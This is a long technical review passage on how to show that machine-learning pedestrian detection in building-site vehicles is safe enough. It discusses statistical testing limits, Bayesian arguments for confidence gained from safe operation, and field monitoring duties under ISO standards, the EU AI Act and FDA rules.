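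Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce testing effort. They asked whether the saving is measurable, what could make the result invalid, which steps are still missing, and whether testers need access to the system's internals. They describe their ratings as subjective. The supplier Continental, which would benefit from shorter tests, funded the work.

**Splitting the acceptance criterion.** A hazardous behaviour does not always injure someone. If the criterion limits injuries, the vehicle may therefore show the behaviour more often than the criterion's rate. ISO's formula gives the tolerable rate of the behaviour:

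R_HB = A / [P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)]

P(E|HB) is the probability that, when the hazardous behaviour occurs, the circumstances make harm possible. P(C|E) is the probability that nobody can then prevent the harm, and P(S|C) is the probability that it is severe enough to count. For the site vehicles, P(E|HB) is 1, because a dangerous failure already includes a person in the path. Suppose in one case in five the person cannot jump clear and the driver cannot brake, and half of these collisions cause serious injury. If A is one serious injury per million hours, R_HB is 10⁻⁶ / (1 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 10⁻⁵ per hour. The testing needed falls to 300,000 hours, or 18 months for 100 vehicles.

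Putze and colleagues found three errors in this formula. Each factor should depend on everything earlier in the chain, not only on the step before. The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although the same injury can result from several. And it takes the factors from field data as if they did not depend on the system under test. They propose an upper bound that adds up every known combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

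P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

The site vehicle can injure a person by not braking, by braking too late or by restarting too soon, so the permitted rate must be divided among all three. It is harder to deal with the way P(C|E) depends on the system itself. If drivers learn to trust the automatic stop and react half as often, P(C|E) might rise from 0.2 to 0.4 or more. Injuries would then at least double, even if the network performed exactly as it did in the test.

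**Splitting the hazardous behaviour.** A vehicle can miss a person only when a person is there. Its expected rate of dangerous failures is therefore:

E[HB] = P(HB | trigger) × E[trigger]

E[trigger] is how often people enter the path, and P(HB | trigger) is the probability that the vehicle fails to stop for them. Testers can estimate the two separately. With one person every ten hours, as assumed earlier, the limit is again 1 failure to stop in 100,000 encounters, and showing this takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure. At one staged encounter a minute, that is 5,000 hours, or three months for ten vehicles. Butler and Finelli also accept that testing becomes feasible for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can receive them quickly in a test.

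The tolerated error is divided between the two estimates, as α₁ and α₂, so the combined confidence is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). Suppose the manufacturer allows a 2.5% chance of error for each estimate and logs 384 encounters in 3,840 hours on customers' sites. The upper bound on the encounter rate is then about 0.11 per hour, the permitted miss rate falls to 9.1 in a million, and the number of staged encounters needed rises to about 406,000.

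This reduces testing for the site vehicles more than any other credible option, but the encounters are difficult to stage. The 406,000 encounters have to show the same mix of postures, clothing and light as real sites, and 50 actors repeating their movements would not provide that many independent trials. Staged tests are at least a quick way to reject a bad network, since the detector from the earlier sections, which misses about 1.5 people in 1,000, would on average fail within the first 700 encounters.

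**Redundancy.** If the vehicle fails to stop only when two independent channels both miss a person, each channel may miss about 1 in 316 people, because 1/316 squared is roughly 1 in 100,000. Testing each channel then takes about 950 failure-free encounters instead of 300,000. This saving depends on the channels failing independently. To rule out a common weakness that makes both channels miss the same 1 in 100,000 people, the manufacturer would need the original 300,000 encounters. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in software versions written by separate teams, where measuring directly how often the versions fail together is as hard as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

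### Changing the statistics

Accepting a lower confidence level reduces the amount of testing needed. ISO 21448 sets no minimum, and Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. At that level, the site vehicles would need about 690,000 failure-free hours instead of 3 million, but a system exactly at the limit would pass half the time. Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who recommends this approach, and warn that others may see an unjustified reduction in confidence as negligence.

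**Sequential testing.** Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two possible failure rates as data arrive and stops once the evidence clearly favours one. Its main advantage is that its rules let testers continue after a failure. It rarely shortens testing in the best case. With α = 0.01, it can require less testing than the zero-failure rule only if testers accept a more than 92% chance of rejecting a system that is good enough. It avoids a restart only if the manufacturer leaves the network unchanged after the failure, which may be hard to defend once somebody knows what went wrong.

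**Bayesian statistics.** A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, which is what the analyst believes about the failure rate before the test. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives the same 3 million hours. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives 1.9 million hours for the same vehicles and evidence. Betschinske and colleagues therefore conclude that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test. Real prior knowledge can change the result in either direction. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) replaces RAND's 275 million miles with 69 million for a confident assessor and 476 million for a doubtful one.

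### Changing or replacing the test hours

Testers can drive vehicles on routes where failures are more likely and then correct for the bias with importance sampling, the reweighting method used in simulations of rare events. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had done this for field tests and measured how much testing it saved. Real routes have so many properties that nobody knows how to weight them all, and a route may coincide with failures without causing them. It is much safer to leave out hours when the system is certain to be inactive, such as the time the site vehicles spend parked.

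Extreme value analysis estimates collision rates from near misses, which are more common than collisions. Analysts record how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a distribution to the most extreme values and extrapolate to the collisions they have not seen. In studies of driving data, this produced collision rates consistent with traffic statistics after far less driving than the zero-failure rule requires, though the estimates depended heavily on how closeness was measured.

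For the site vehicles, the measure might be the distance left when the vehicle stops. This would work for late braking, where gaps of 50 cm, 20 cm and 5 cm are successively closer to a collision. It may not work for a person whom the network never detects, because the vehicle could stop 3 m short of everybody else and those distances would not reveal the failure. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that software often fails because of a particular combination of circumstances rather than an excess of some measurable stress.

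If testers keep the raw camera footage, they can run a retrained network on it in the laboratory without driving the hours again. This softens the rule that a failure restarts the test. The footage has to come from the final hardware, because a camera's resolution, position and vibration can all affect detection. It also goes out of date as the world changes. The manufacturer would have to choose a camera before the trial and keep some of the footage out of training.

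In scenario-based testing, testers can list the relevant scenarios, estimate how often each occurs, simulate or stage each one to see how the system responds, and add up the expected failures. Many researchers expect this approach to dominate the testing of automated vehicles. However, Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed level of sufficient coverage and no complete way to describe every real-world factor that might matter. Testers also sample only some values of each factor and assume that the system behaves similarly in between, which is not always true. They still need field data to estimate how often scenarios occur.

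The review concludes that none of the ten approaches can fully replace field testing, and none is both widely accepted and fully worked out. Developers can combine them. For example, the site vehicles' manufacturer could stage encounters and replay the footage after each round of retraining. But each approach adds its own assumptions, and a combination depends on all of them.

### What has to stay true for ten years

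The risk that an unsafe system passes the test by luck is fairly small, although the tolerated error α attracts attention because it is chosen explicitly. A system at twice the permitted rate passes the 3-million-hour test only 0.25% of the time, and one at three times the rate passes about once in 8,000 attempts. A system that passes by luck is therefore likely to exceed the permitted rate only slightly.

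These figures hold only if the test conditions match those in service. The Poisson model uses a constant failure rate, but the frozen network's miss rate rose fourfold in the crouching example. A system could correctly pass the test at one dangerous failure per million hours and then run at four per million for the rest of its service life, whatever the value of α.

The manufacturer can get some protection from a safety factor. To allow for a fourfold rise in the failure rate, it would test against 0.25 failures per million hours, which takes 12 million failure-free hours, or 60 years for 100 vehicles. It would have to guess the size of the factor, because the changes the factor is meant to cover have not happened yet.

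The formula gives the same result for 1,500 vehicles running for one year as for 100 running for 15, but the larger trial would cover more sites and crews and only one year's clothing, machinery and building methods. The smaller trial would cover more years, but the product would be obsolete before the trial ended.

ISO 21448 calls for developers to check after release whether their estimate of residual risk was right. Suppose that conditions on customers' sites do raise the rate to four per million hours. The manufacturer of a connected fleet would have expected at most three dangerous failures in the first eight weeks but would record about 12, and it could act. At the earlier reporting rate of 1 in 20, the manufacturer of the unconnected fleet would receive about four reports in the first year instead of one. It could not tell whether the vehicles were failing more often or customers were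 reporting more. Over ten years, the unconnected fleet would have 800 dangerous failures instead of 200.

Many proposals for overcoming the limits of testing depend on this kind of check. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that evolve with the technology, and Song and colleagues propose a testing process that uses operational experience to choose further tests. Neither helps an unconnected product much, except through what its manufacturer learns from other products before releasing it.

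Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that the software can be less dependable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. The site vehicles could meet their criterion within that limit. If a fence kept nine out of ten people out of the path, encounters would fall to one every 100 hours, and the network could miss 1 person in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 failure-free encounters instead of 300,000. The argument would then depend partly on the fence, but a site manager can check the fence every morning, which nobody on site can do for the network's miss rate.

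## Confidence gained from safe operation

Airliner software needs a failure rate too low to demonstrate with any affordable amount of test flying, yet authorities certify new types of aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains how this can be reasonable. Its theory relies partly on watching the first aircraft in service, so it is less useful to the site vehicles' manufacturer than to an aviation authority.

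### The chance of having no fault

Regulators require aircraft to be safe enough that no catastrophic failure is expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. That lifetime may include 100 million to a billion flights, whereas there might be 1,000 test flights before certification. Most assurance work is done on the ground, where reviewers examine requirements, specifications and code. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, compared with 26 for the much less critical Level D. Reviewers do not expect to find faults at this late stage, and Rushby and colleagues argue that the extra effort on more critical software raises confidence that there are no faults of the relevant kind.

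Let p be the probability that the software has no fault capable of causing the failure in question. If it does have one, let q be the probability that it fails on any given demand, such as a flight. The chance of surviving n independent demands is then:

P(no failure in n demands) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term covers software without such a fault, which never fails in this way. The second covers faulty software that happens not to fail in n demands. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.001, the chance of surviving 1,000 demands is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368, or about 0.937. For 100,000 demands it is 0.900, and it never falls below p. The zero-failure rule gives no such lower bound, because it shows only that the failure rate is below some limit, and any rate above zero eventually produces a failure.

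Rushby and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis about how certification works and proposed ways to test it. One was to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives address. The answers would give an estimate of p, but it would be only as good as the certifiers' judgement. Careful development can still produce seriously flawed software. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control software was certain to destroy the rocket, and early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

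### Assuming the worst about the rest

The assessor also needs a value for q, which is even harder to justify than p. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor doesn't have to choose one. They state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, and use the prior that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose the system has already handled k demands without failure. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it also survives the next m is:

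P(next m | first k) = [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(k+m)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^k]

If the future period is as long as the past one, then m = k. With p = 0.9 and x = (1 − q)^k, the chance of survival is (0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x). This is close to 1 when x is almost 1, because a fault that rare will hardly ever cause a failure in the next period, and also when x is almost 0, because a fault that common would already have caused one. The chance of survival is lowest at x ≈ 0.487, where it is 0.974.

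The manufacturer of the site vehicles could apply this to the million-hour trial of 500 vehicles described earlier, counting each hour as a demand. Suppose p = 0.9 for the vehicle as a whole, and observers confirm that there were no dangerous failures.

| Future operation | Multiple of the trial | Worst-case chance of no dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| A second trial of the same size | 1 | 97.4% |
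| The fleet's first three months | 5 | 94.0% |
| Its first year | 20 | 91.7% |
| Its whole life | 200 | 90.3% |
| Five such fleets | 1,000 | 90.1% |

For the second trial, the worst fault would cause about 0.72 failures per million hours, which is rare enough for the first trial to miss. For the fleet's whole life, the trial adds only 0.3 percentage points to p, the 90% confidence that the assessor had at the start.

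The method needs much more evidence when initial confidence is weak. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares it with the reasoning of an assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. That assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% confident that the next 46 will also be failure-free. A conservative assessor who commits to only part of the same belief needs about 39,000 to 47,000, depending on which part.

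If the assessor has stated only p, a single failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, however many successes came before it. This is because the failure proves that a fault exists, and the assessor has said nothing about how often a faulty system could fail. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can avoid this by stating more beliefs in advance, such as a high probability that the system is very reliable even if it is imperfect.

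### From a small fleet to a large one

Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers initially need confidence only in, say, the first six months of operation, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the entire lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, the experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, a process called *bootstrapping*. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how quickly a fleet may grow.

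The "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation for which the chance of having no accident stays above a chosen level. To be 95% confident of no accident over a future period five times as long as the past period of safe operation, an assessor needs an initial confidence of p = 0.92. For a future period equal to the past one, p = 0.82 is enough, and for one a fifth as long, p = 0.5. Modest initial confidence can therefore justify a further period of operation that is short compared with the past one.

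A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner in calendar time. If the manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of elapsed time. A horizon of k times past operation then lasts only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the past period. For k = 5, this is 1.45, so a year of growth without accidents supports confidence in about another year and a half.

The change from a pilot to mass production is more abrupt. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for 24 months, which gives 120 vehicle-months of experience and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. The same five vehicles would take ten years to use that up, but if the factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses it up in about ten months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. In either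 case, the horizon lengthens again as operation continues without accidents.

An assessor should not multiply the worst-case figures for successive stages, because each figure assumes a different worst-case value of q and a real vehicle has only one. Eight doublings would take the site vehicles from 1 million hours to 256 million. Multiplying the figures for those stages gives 0.974⁸, or about 0.81, while calculating the whole period at once gives 0.90.

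### What staging achieves without observation

Releasing vehicles in stages limits harm because somebody sees the first failure while the fleet is still small and then stops or repairs the vehicles. The staging itself does not make the vehicles safer. Suppose the vehicles have probability p of never failing, and otherwise fail with probability q in each hour of fleet operation. If the fleet runs for n₁ hours, pauses, and then runs for another n₂, its chance of completing both stages without a failure is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n₁+n₂), the same as if it had never paused.

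Suppose the site vehicles have an undiscovered fault that causes one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, ten times the permitted rate. The manufacturer sells 100 vehicles and waits a year before selling the other 9,900. The first 100 run for 200,000 hours in total, with two expected failures. If the manufacturer learned of every failure, it would have an 86% chance of discovering the fault before selling the rest. If it learns of only 1 failure in 20, as assumed earlier, it has a 90% chance of learning of none. In that case, it would sell the remaining vehicles, which would have about 1,980 dangerous failures over their lives.

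If customers report 1 failure in 20, then 20 million hours without a report provide only as much evidence of safety as 1 million observed hours without a failure. The manufacturer needs to know the reporting rate to make this conversion, and it cannot measure that rate without observing the vehicles some other way.

The manufacturer could still sell the vehicles in stages, fit recorders to the early ones, and have reviewers check the recordings for people the component failed to detect. Finding a failure would then protect customers who had not yet bought a vehicle, but existing owners would depend on a recall. Once the last vehicle was sold, every customer would depend on a recall.

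### Why p cannot describe the network alone

The site vehicles' network fails to detect about 1.5 in every 1,000 people. Its developers know it makes dangerous errors, so the probability that it has no relevant fault is zero. More test images cannot raise that probability, although retraining might make the errors rarer.

Bishop and colleagues accept that it is generally implausible for control functions that depend heavily on machine learning to be fault-free. They suggest that p could instead rest on a simple safety monitor, such as one that measures the distance to a fixed obstacle and brakes if the vehicle approaches too fast. For the site vehicles, p would then be the probability that the complete vehicle always stops for a person, even when the network misses one. Only an independent fallback could justify a high value of p. Developers would also need to assess the fallback together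 with the network, because its effectiveness depends on which errors the network makes.

Bishop and colleagues consider this more plausible for specialised vehicles in controlled surroundings, such as a heavy truck in an opencast mine, than for cars on public roads. The site vehicles are somewhere in between. They move slowly and could work behind fences, but the obstacles they must avoid are people, who crouch, carry things and step out from behind stacks of pipes.

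An alternative is to replace "no fault" with "a failure probability below a very small limit". This works only while the period of operation is short enough that a failure probability at the limit adds almost no risk. A site vehicle that exactly meets the criterion of one dangerous failure per million hours is acceptable, yet a fleet of such vehicles has a 10% chance of a failure within 105,000 hours of combined operation, which 10,000 vehicles running together reach in less than 11 hours. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes inadequate once even an acceptably safe fleet can expect accidents.

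For such systems, an assessor can bound the probability of an accident on the next demand instead. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, start with a claim that the failure probability is at most q_L. If the claim has probability p_L of being right, and the failure probability is at most q_H when it is wrong, then:

P(accident on next demand) ≤ p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

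With q_L = 10⁻⁹, p_L = 99% and q_H = 10⁻³, the bound is about 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so a stricter claim held with the same confidence would hardly reduce the bound.

Operation without accidents gradually lowers the bound. In one example, an assessor is initially 80% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. The site vehicles have the same limit for encounters with people. After 1,000 accident-free demands, the assessor still has to allow for about 1 failure in 10,000 demands. At one encounter every ten hours, five site vehicles would need a year to accumulate 1,000 encounters, and somebody would have to check every one.

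### The objection to bootstrapping

Koopman rejects this kind of reasoning for self-driving cars. His slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), list three forms of bootstrapping: accumulating miles, deploying in phases, and "probably perfect" arguments. He concludes that none will work as people hope, and that "safety testing" without a human driver is unsafe. According to the talk's abstract, *SCSC Talk* (2022), these approaches expose other road users to undue risk. Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing.

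The survival formula supports part of this objection. Before any operation, the worst-case chance of completing even a short first stage without a failure is p. With p = 0.9, the people around the first vehicles could face a 10% chance of at least one failure, with no earlier operation to reduce it. A small fleet exposes fewer people to that risk but does not make each vehicle safer. A trial of the site vehicles with attentive drivers ready to brake would be easier to defend, provided the manufacturer counted every necessary intervention as a failure.

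In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures, Koopman (2025) also points out that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier operating experience. In the same discussion, Chambers (2025) argues that changing even one parameter of a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours.

Replying to criticism of the mileage figures, Strigini (2025, quoted in Chambers) agrees that the assumption of unchanging conditions is usually wrong. But Strigini argues that if the evidence is too weak to support a claim even under that assumption, the claim is certainly too optimistic. The calculation can therefore be used to reject excessive claims, even where it can't establish safety. Strigini adds that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.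 This reply answers the point about changing conditions but does not settle whether bystanders should bear the risk of the first stage.

Bishop and colleagues' model requires the software and its pattern of use to stay the same. A frozen machine learning model meets the software condition, as it does for a proven-in-use argument, but the manufacturer of an unconnected fleet cannot confirm that the pattern of use has not changed.

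### What the operational records must contain

A manufacturer's field log might give the number of errors but not whether the vehicle missed a person (a false negative) or stopped for an empty jacket (a false positive). In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate how much this omission matters for a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car may continue. They imagine an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions.

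Until an error occurs, it makes no difference whether an assessor takes the type of error into account. Suppose one error follows 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores its type needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who considers it needs about 10 trillion. A good monitor might make one type of error far more rarely than the other, so an error of that type can be much stronger evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never make that type of error, no number of correct decisions is enough. When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result.

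They also consider errors that are not independent. Worst-case confidence then rises at first with the length of a failure-free run but eventually falls, because a very long run may just reflect persistently easy conditions. For example, a site vehicle that works through a dry summer without failing might have a long record but little experience of rain.

To use the more detailed method, the manufacturer would have to log each decision with the software version, the sensor inputs and the conditions, and someone would have to judge whether each decision was right. That is difficult when the vehicle stops, because stopping may prevent the event that would have shown whether the stop was necessary. Reviewers then have to reconstruct what would have happened if the vehicle had not stopped.

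Records of safe operation in one setting may still provide some evidence of safety in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated safely in autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of the first period and 9% of the second. The assessor is 90% confident that the second period is no more dangerous than the first, and 80% confident that the probability of failure in each is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios.

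In a numerical example, an assessor wants to show that the failure probability in the new period, spring and summer, is at most 1 in 1,000. With 200 failure-free scenarios from that period, worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 old scenarios from autumn and winter, also failure-free, raises it to about 89.9%. The 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones, and each further old scenario adds less.

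This method needs failure-free counts from the old setting, enough information about both settings to compare their scenarios, and preferably some counts from the new setting. The manufacturer of the site vehicles could use it before release to apply evidence from one trial site to another that is probably easier. The manufacturer could not use it for a move from stacking pallets to laying pipes, because laying pipes is more dangerous work for this network.

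An average can also hide differences between situations. *CUBICS* divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate estimate for each. It then weights the estimates by how often the situations occur. *CUBICS* tests this method on an image detector trained with a public driving data set, counting each labelled person as detected or missed.

Overall, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or about 65%. In rain at night it found 218 of 375. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22, and CUBICS estimates its success rate in those conditions as 25%. CUBICS adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the counts, giving (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 0.25, so that very small samples don't produce extreme results. Even if the detector had found all 22 people, the estimate would be 23 / 24, or about 96%. CUBICS also reports the uncertainty of each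 estimate, which helps engineers distinguish situations where the detector is weak from those that need more data.

Mislabelled conditions can distort these estimates. When the developers deliberately labelled results from clear days as foggy, the estimated success rate in fog rose, even though the detector was no better in fog. The method also counts missing a nearby, fully visible person the same as missing a distant, hidden one. Like factor tables, it has hardly any data for many combinations of factors, and it omits situations that nobody thought of.

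CUBICS needs labelled hits and misses for each situation, plus the frequency of each situation in use. The manufacturer can collect the labelled hits and misses before release, as the experiment with existing images shows. It can estimate the frequencies from a trial on customers' sites but cannot update them after release. A site manager who knew the estimate for each situation could at least see that a month of pipe-laying would expose people to the situation in which the network performs worst.

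## What standards and regulators expect after release

A manufacturer that cannot observe its products struggles to use their record of safe operation as evidence of safety. It may also struggle to comply with standards and laws, which increasingly call for manufacturers to look for dangers in products they have already sold.

### How operation entered the SOTIF standard

ISO's 2019 SOTIF specification divided the work into three phases: design, verification and validation. The last of its twelve clauses covers release, and none covers operation. The full standard, published in 2022, adds a thirteenth clause on the period after the function reaches end users. Its introduction also lists operation as a phase of SOTIF work and gives field monitoring of incidents as an example. The 2019 specification was mainly for emergency braking and driver assistance, where a driver watches the road, while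 the 2022 standard covers every level of automation, including cars in which nobody watches the road.

Clause 13 has two main parts, a set of topics to observe and a process for evaluating and resolving problems. According to Betschinske and colleagues, developers must define a field monitoring process to ensure that the system stays safe in operation. LHP Engineering Solutions' *The Guide to SOTIF ISO 21448* (2024) includes weather, driving laws and how a vehicle handles under different loads among the things that can change. For the site vehicles, the topics might include new protective clothing, new machines and longer working hours. On these accounts, the clause requires a process rather than a data link, so the manufacturer could learn about a new clothing rule from a trade journal.

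Makers of connected cars can do much more. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) presents a method that its developers applied to BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car without constant supervision. In one example, a team working around the clock analyses every case in which a customer's car brings itself to a safe stop. If unexpected incidents cluster in one area, preset criteria trigger an immediate shutdown of the function there. The paper reports that the BMW fleet is operating within expected norms, but gives no figures.

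Functional safety has long used slower sources. Wiedenhofer, in *Field Monitoring and the Continuous Pursuit of Functional Safety*, explains that ISO 26262 also makes manufacturers responsible for field monitoring, which involves evaluating customer returns and failures in use. This monitoring suits faults better than functional insufficiencies. Engineers can find a broken camera cable in a returned vehicle, but a vehicle that failed to detect a crouching man has nothing broken, so they can examine the failure only if the vehicle stored the image.

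### Why a fixed model needs watching

The BMW framework gives three reasons for monitoring. Developers may have overlooked a hazardous scenario, real conditions may differ from their assumptions, and the frequency of hazardous scenarios may shift over time, possibly because of the automated vehicles themselves.

As with the crouching workers, a shift between familiar conditions can have a large effect. Suppose the site vehicles have an improved network that misses 0.01% of people by day and 0.5% at night. If 5% of encounters happen at night, the overall miss rate is:

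0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.000345

Customers then add night shifts to meet their deadlines, and the night share rises to 30%:

0.70 × 0.0001 + 0.30 × 0.005 = 0.00157

The miss rate is now about 4.5 times as high. If dangerous failures rise in proportion, the fleet will have about 91 a year instead of 20.

The manufacturer measured both miss rates before release, so it only needs the night share to work this out. Customers could supply that from their shift rosters, without anyone having to observe a missed person. The same method works for any change in the mix of conditions if the manufacturer has tested each condition separately.

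Sensor ageing has to be treated differently because the same scene now produces a different image. Dust scratches the lens cover, and vibration can shift the camera. The BMW framework notes that software generally does not age, and suggests a Poisson process with a changing failure rate where sensor ageing matters. The expected number of failures is then the area under the curve of that rate. If the fleet starts with 20 dangerous failures a year and ageing cameras add another 2 a year with each year that passes, the total over ten years is:

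∫₀¹⁰ (20 + 2t) dt = 300

With cameras that did not age, it would be 200.

*Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) tested several object and anomaly detectors on thermal video recorded at one location over eight months. Performance was most closely related to temperature, humidity, the day-night cycle and the amount of activity in the scene. Retraining the models when conditions drifted improved later performance by an average of 25%. Thermal cameras respond to temperature more directly than ordinary ones, so the site vehicles might show a smaller seasonal effect, but a trial that ran only in summer would not reveal how large it was.

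New kinds of object are harder to allow for. A worker in a powered exoskeleton may look unlike anybody in the training photographs, and the manufacturer has no measured miss rate for such workers to put into the calculation. To measure one, the manufacturer has to learn that exoskeletons are being used on building sites, photograph workers wearing them, and test its copy of the network on the photographs.

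### Periodic review and performance indicators

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, covers operation. Its headings include periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, guidance for safe use, field data collection and evaluation of field risk. They end with countermeasures, including retraining, renewed validation and approval, and redeployment. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that companies need ways to respond to unacceptable risks, and that any modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to service.

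It is less clear whether this requires a live connection. An article in All About Industries, by a product strategist at the software testing company Parasoft, describes Clause 14 as requiring continuous monitoring and includes over-the-air updates in its description. ISO's headings are less specific, and a yearly review after service visits would arguably count as "periodic". On that reading, the site vehicles' manufacturer could carry out most of the clause, including retraining and approval, but not redeployment.

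Manufacturers can prepare part of their response before release. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a network that recognises stop signs. One objective of the design phase is to choose architectural measures against insufficiencies discovered only after deployment. On a site vehicle, one such measure could be a key-operated switch that limits the vehicle to walking pace. If the manufacturer later discovered a dangerous condition, it could write to customers and ask them to turn the key. The switch is crude, but site managers could use it even if they could not recognise the condition themselves.

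Companies have little experience of what assessors will accept. In *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed developers and researchers about ISO/PAS 8800. Some individuals knew the specification, but formal company procedures for conforming to it were largely absent. The study was a master's thesis with twelve interviews in its main phase, so it gives only a rough picture of the industry.

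UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, ties monitoring to the safety case through *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold to check whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. An injury count would be one indicator, but a useful set also includes measurements that give warning before anyone is hurt. The invented examples below would suit the site vehicles.

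| Claim in the safety case | The claim is in doubt if | Source without a data link |
|---|---|---|
| Night work is rare | More than 5% of running hours are at night | Hour counter read at the yearly service |
| People seldom enter the path | The vehicle stops for people more than once in ten hours | Stop counter read at the yearly service |
| The camera stays sharp | It cannot resolve a standard test chart | Technician's inspection |
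| Clothing resembles the training photographs | Workers receive a new type of garment | Site manager's report |

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats a crossed threshold as a sign that the safety argument may need an update. It says the argument should remain valid for as long as the product is in service, and it treats field data as the main source of improvements to the argument. New laws, standards and best practices can also trigger an update, and the manufacturer of an unconnected product learns of these as quickly as anyone else.

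The indicators do not require live data, but if technicians read the hour counter only once a year, a rise in night work goes unnoticed for six months on average. In the earlier example, about 36 extra dangerous failures would occur before the manufacturer knew of the change. That is far better than not learning of it for ten years, but it does not meet the demand for an argument that is never invalid.

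ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification for automated driving systems, assumes that the manufacturer can also act on what it learns from monitoring. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the standard's post-deployment period as including operational monitoring, change management, and field updates and maintenance. In the paper's own framework, which builds on the standard, monitoring results lead to new system requirements and test cases.

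### Duties in law

The EU's AI Act imposes monitoring duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes AI safety components in many regulated products. Article 72 requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, so the Act does not require telemetry, but a manufacturer that only waited for complaints would probably not comply. High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically, and a site vehicle could store these logs on board. Organisations that use high-risk systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

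The high-risk obligations were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for systems embedded in products. A provisional political agreement of 7 May 2026 would delay these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the online guide *Incident Reporting and Post-Market Monitoring*. The agreement still needed formal adoption when the guide described it two days after its announcement.

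Under a transitional rule in the Act, high-risk systems already on the market at the cut-off date generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A fleet sold before that date and never modified could therefore stay outside these duties for its whole service life, while a connected fleet might come under them through a major update. This is a strange result from a safety point of view, because the frozen fleet is harder to correct.

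In the United States, medical devices that contain AI are subject to the general reporting rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. The FDA can also order further surveillance of some devices, including certain implants. These requirements do not depend on the device being connected. A manufacturer that intends to change an AI device can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Such plans are not useful for frozen models, because these will not change. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also discussed plans for monitoring the performance of AI devices after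 release, but such guidance does not bind manufacturers.

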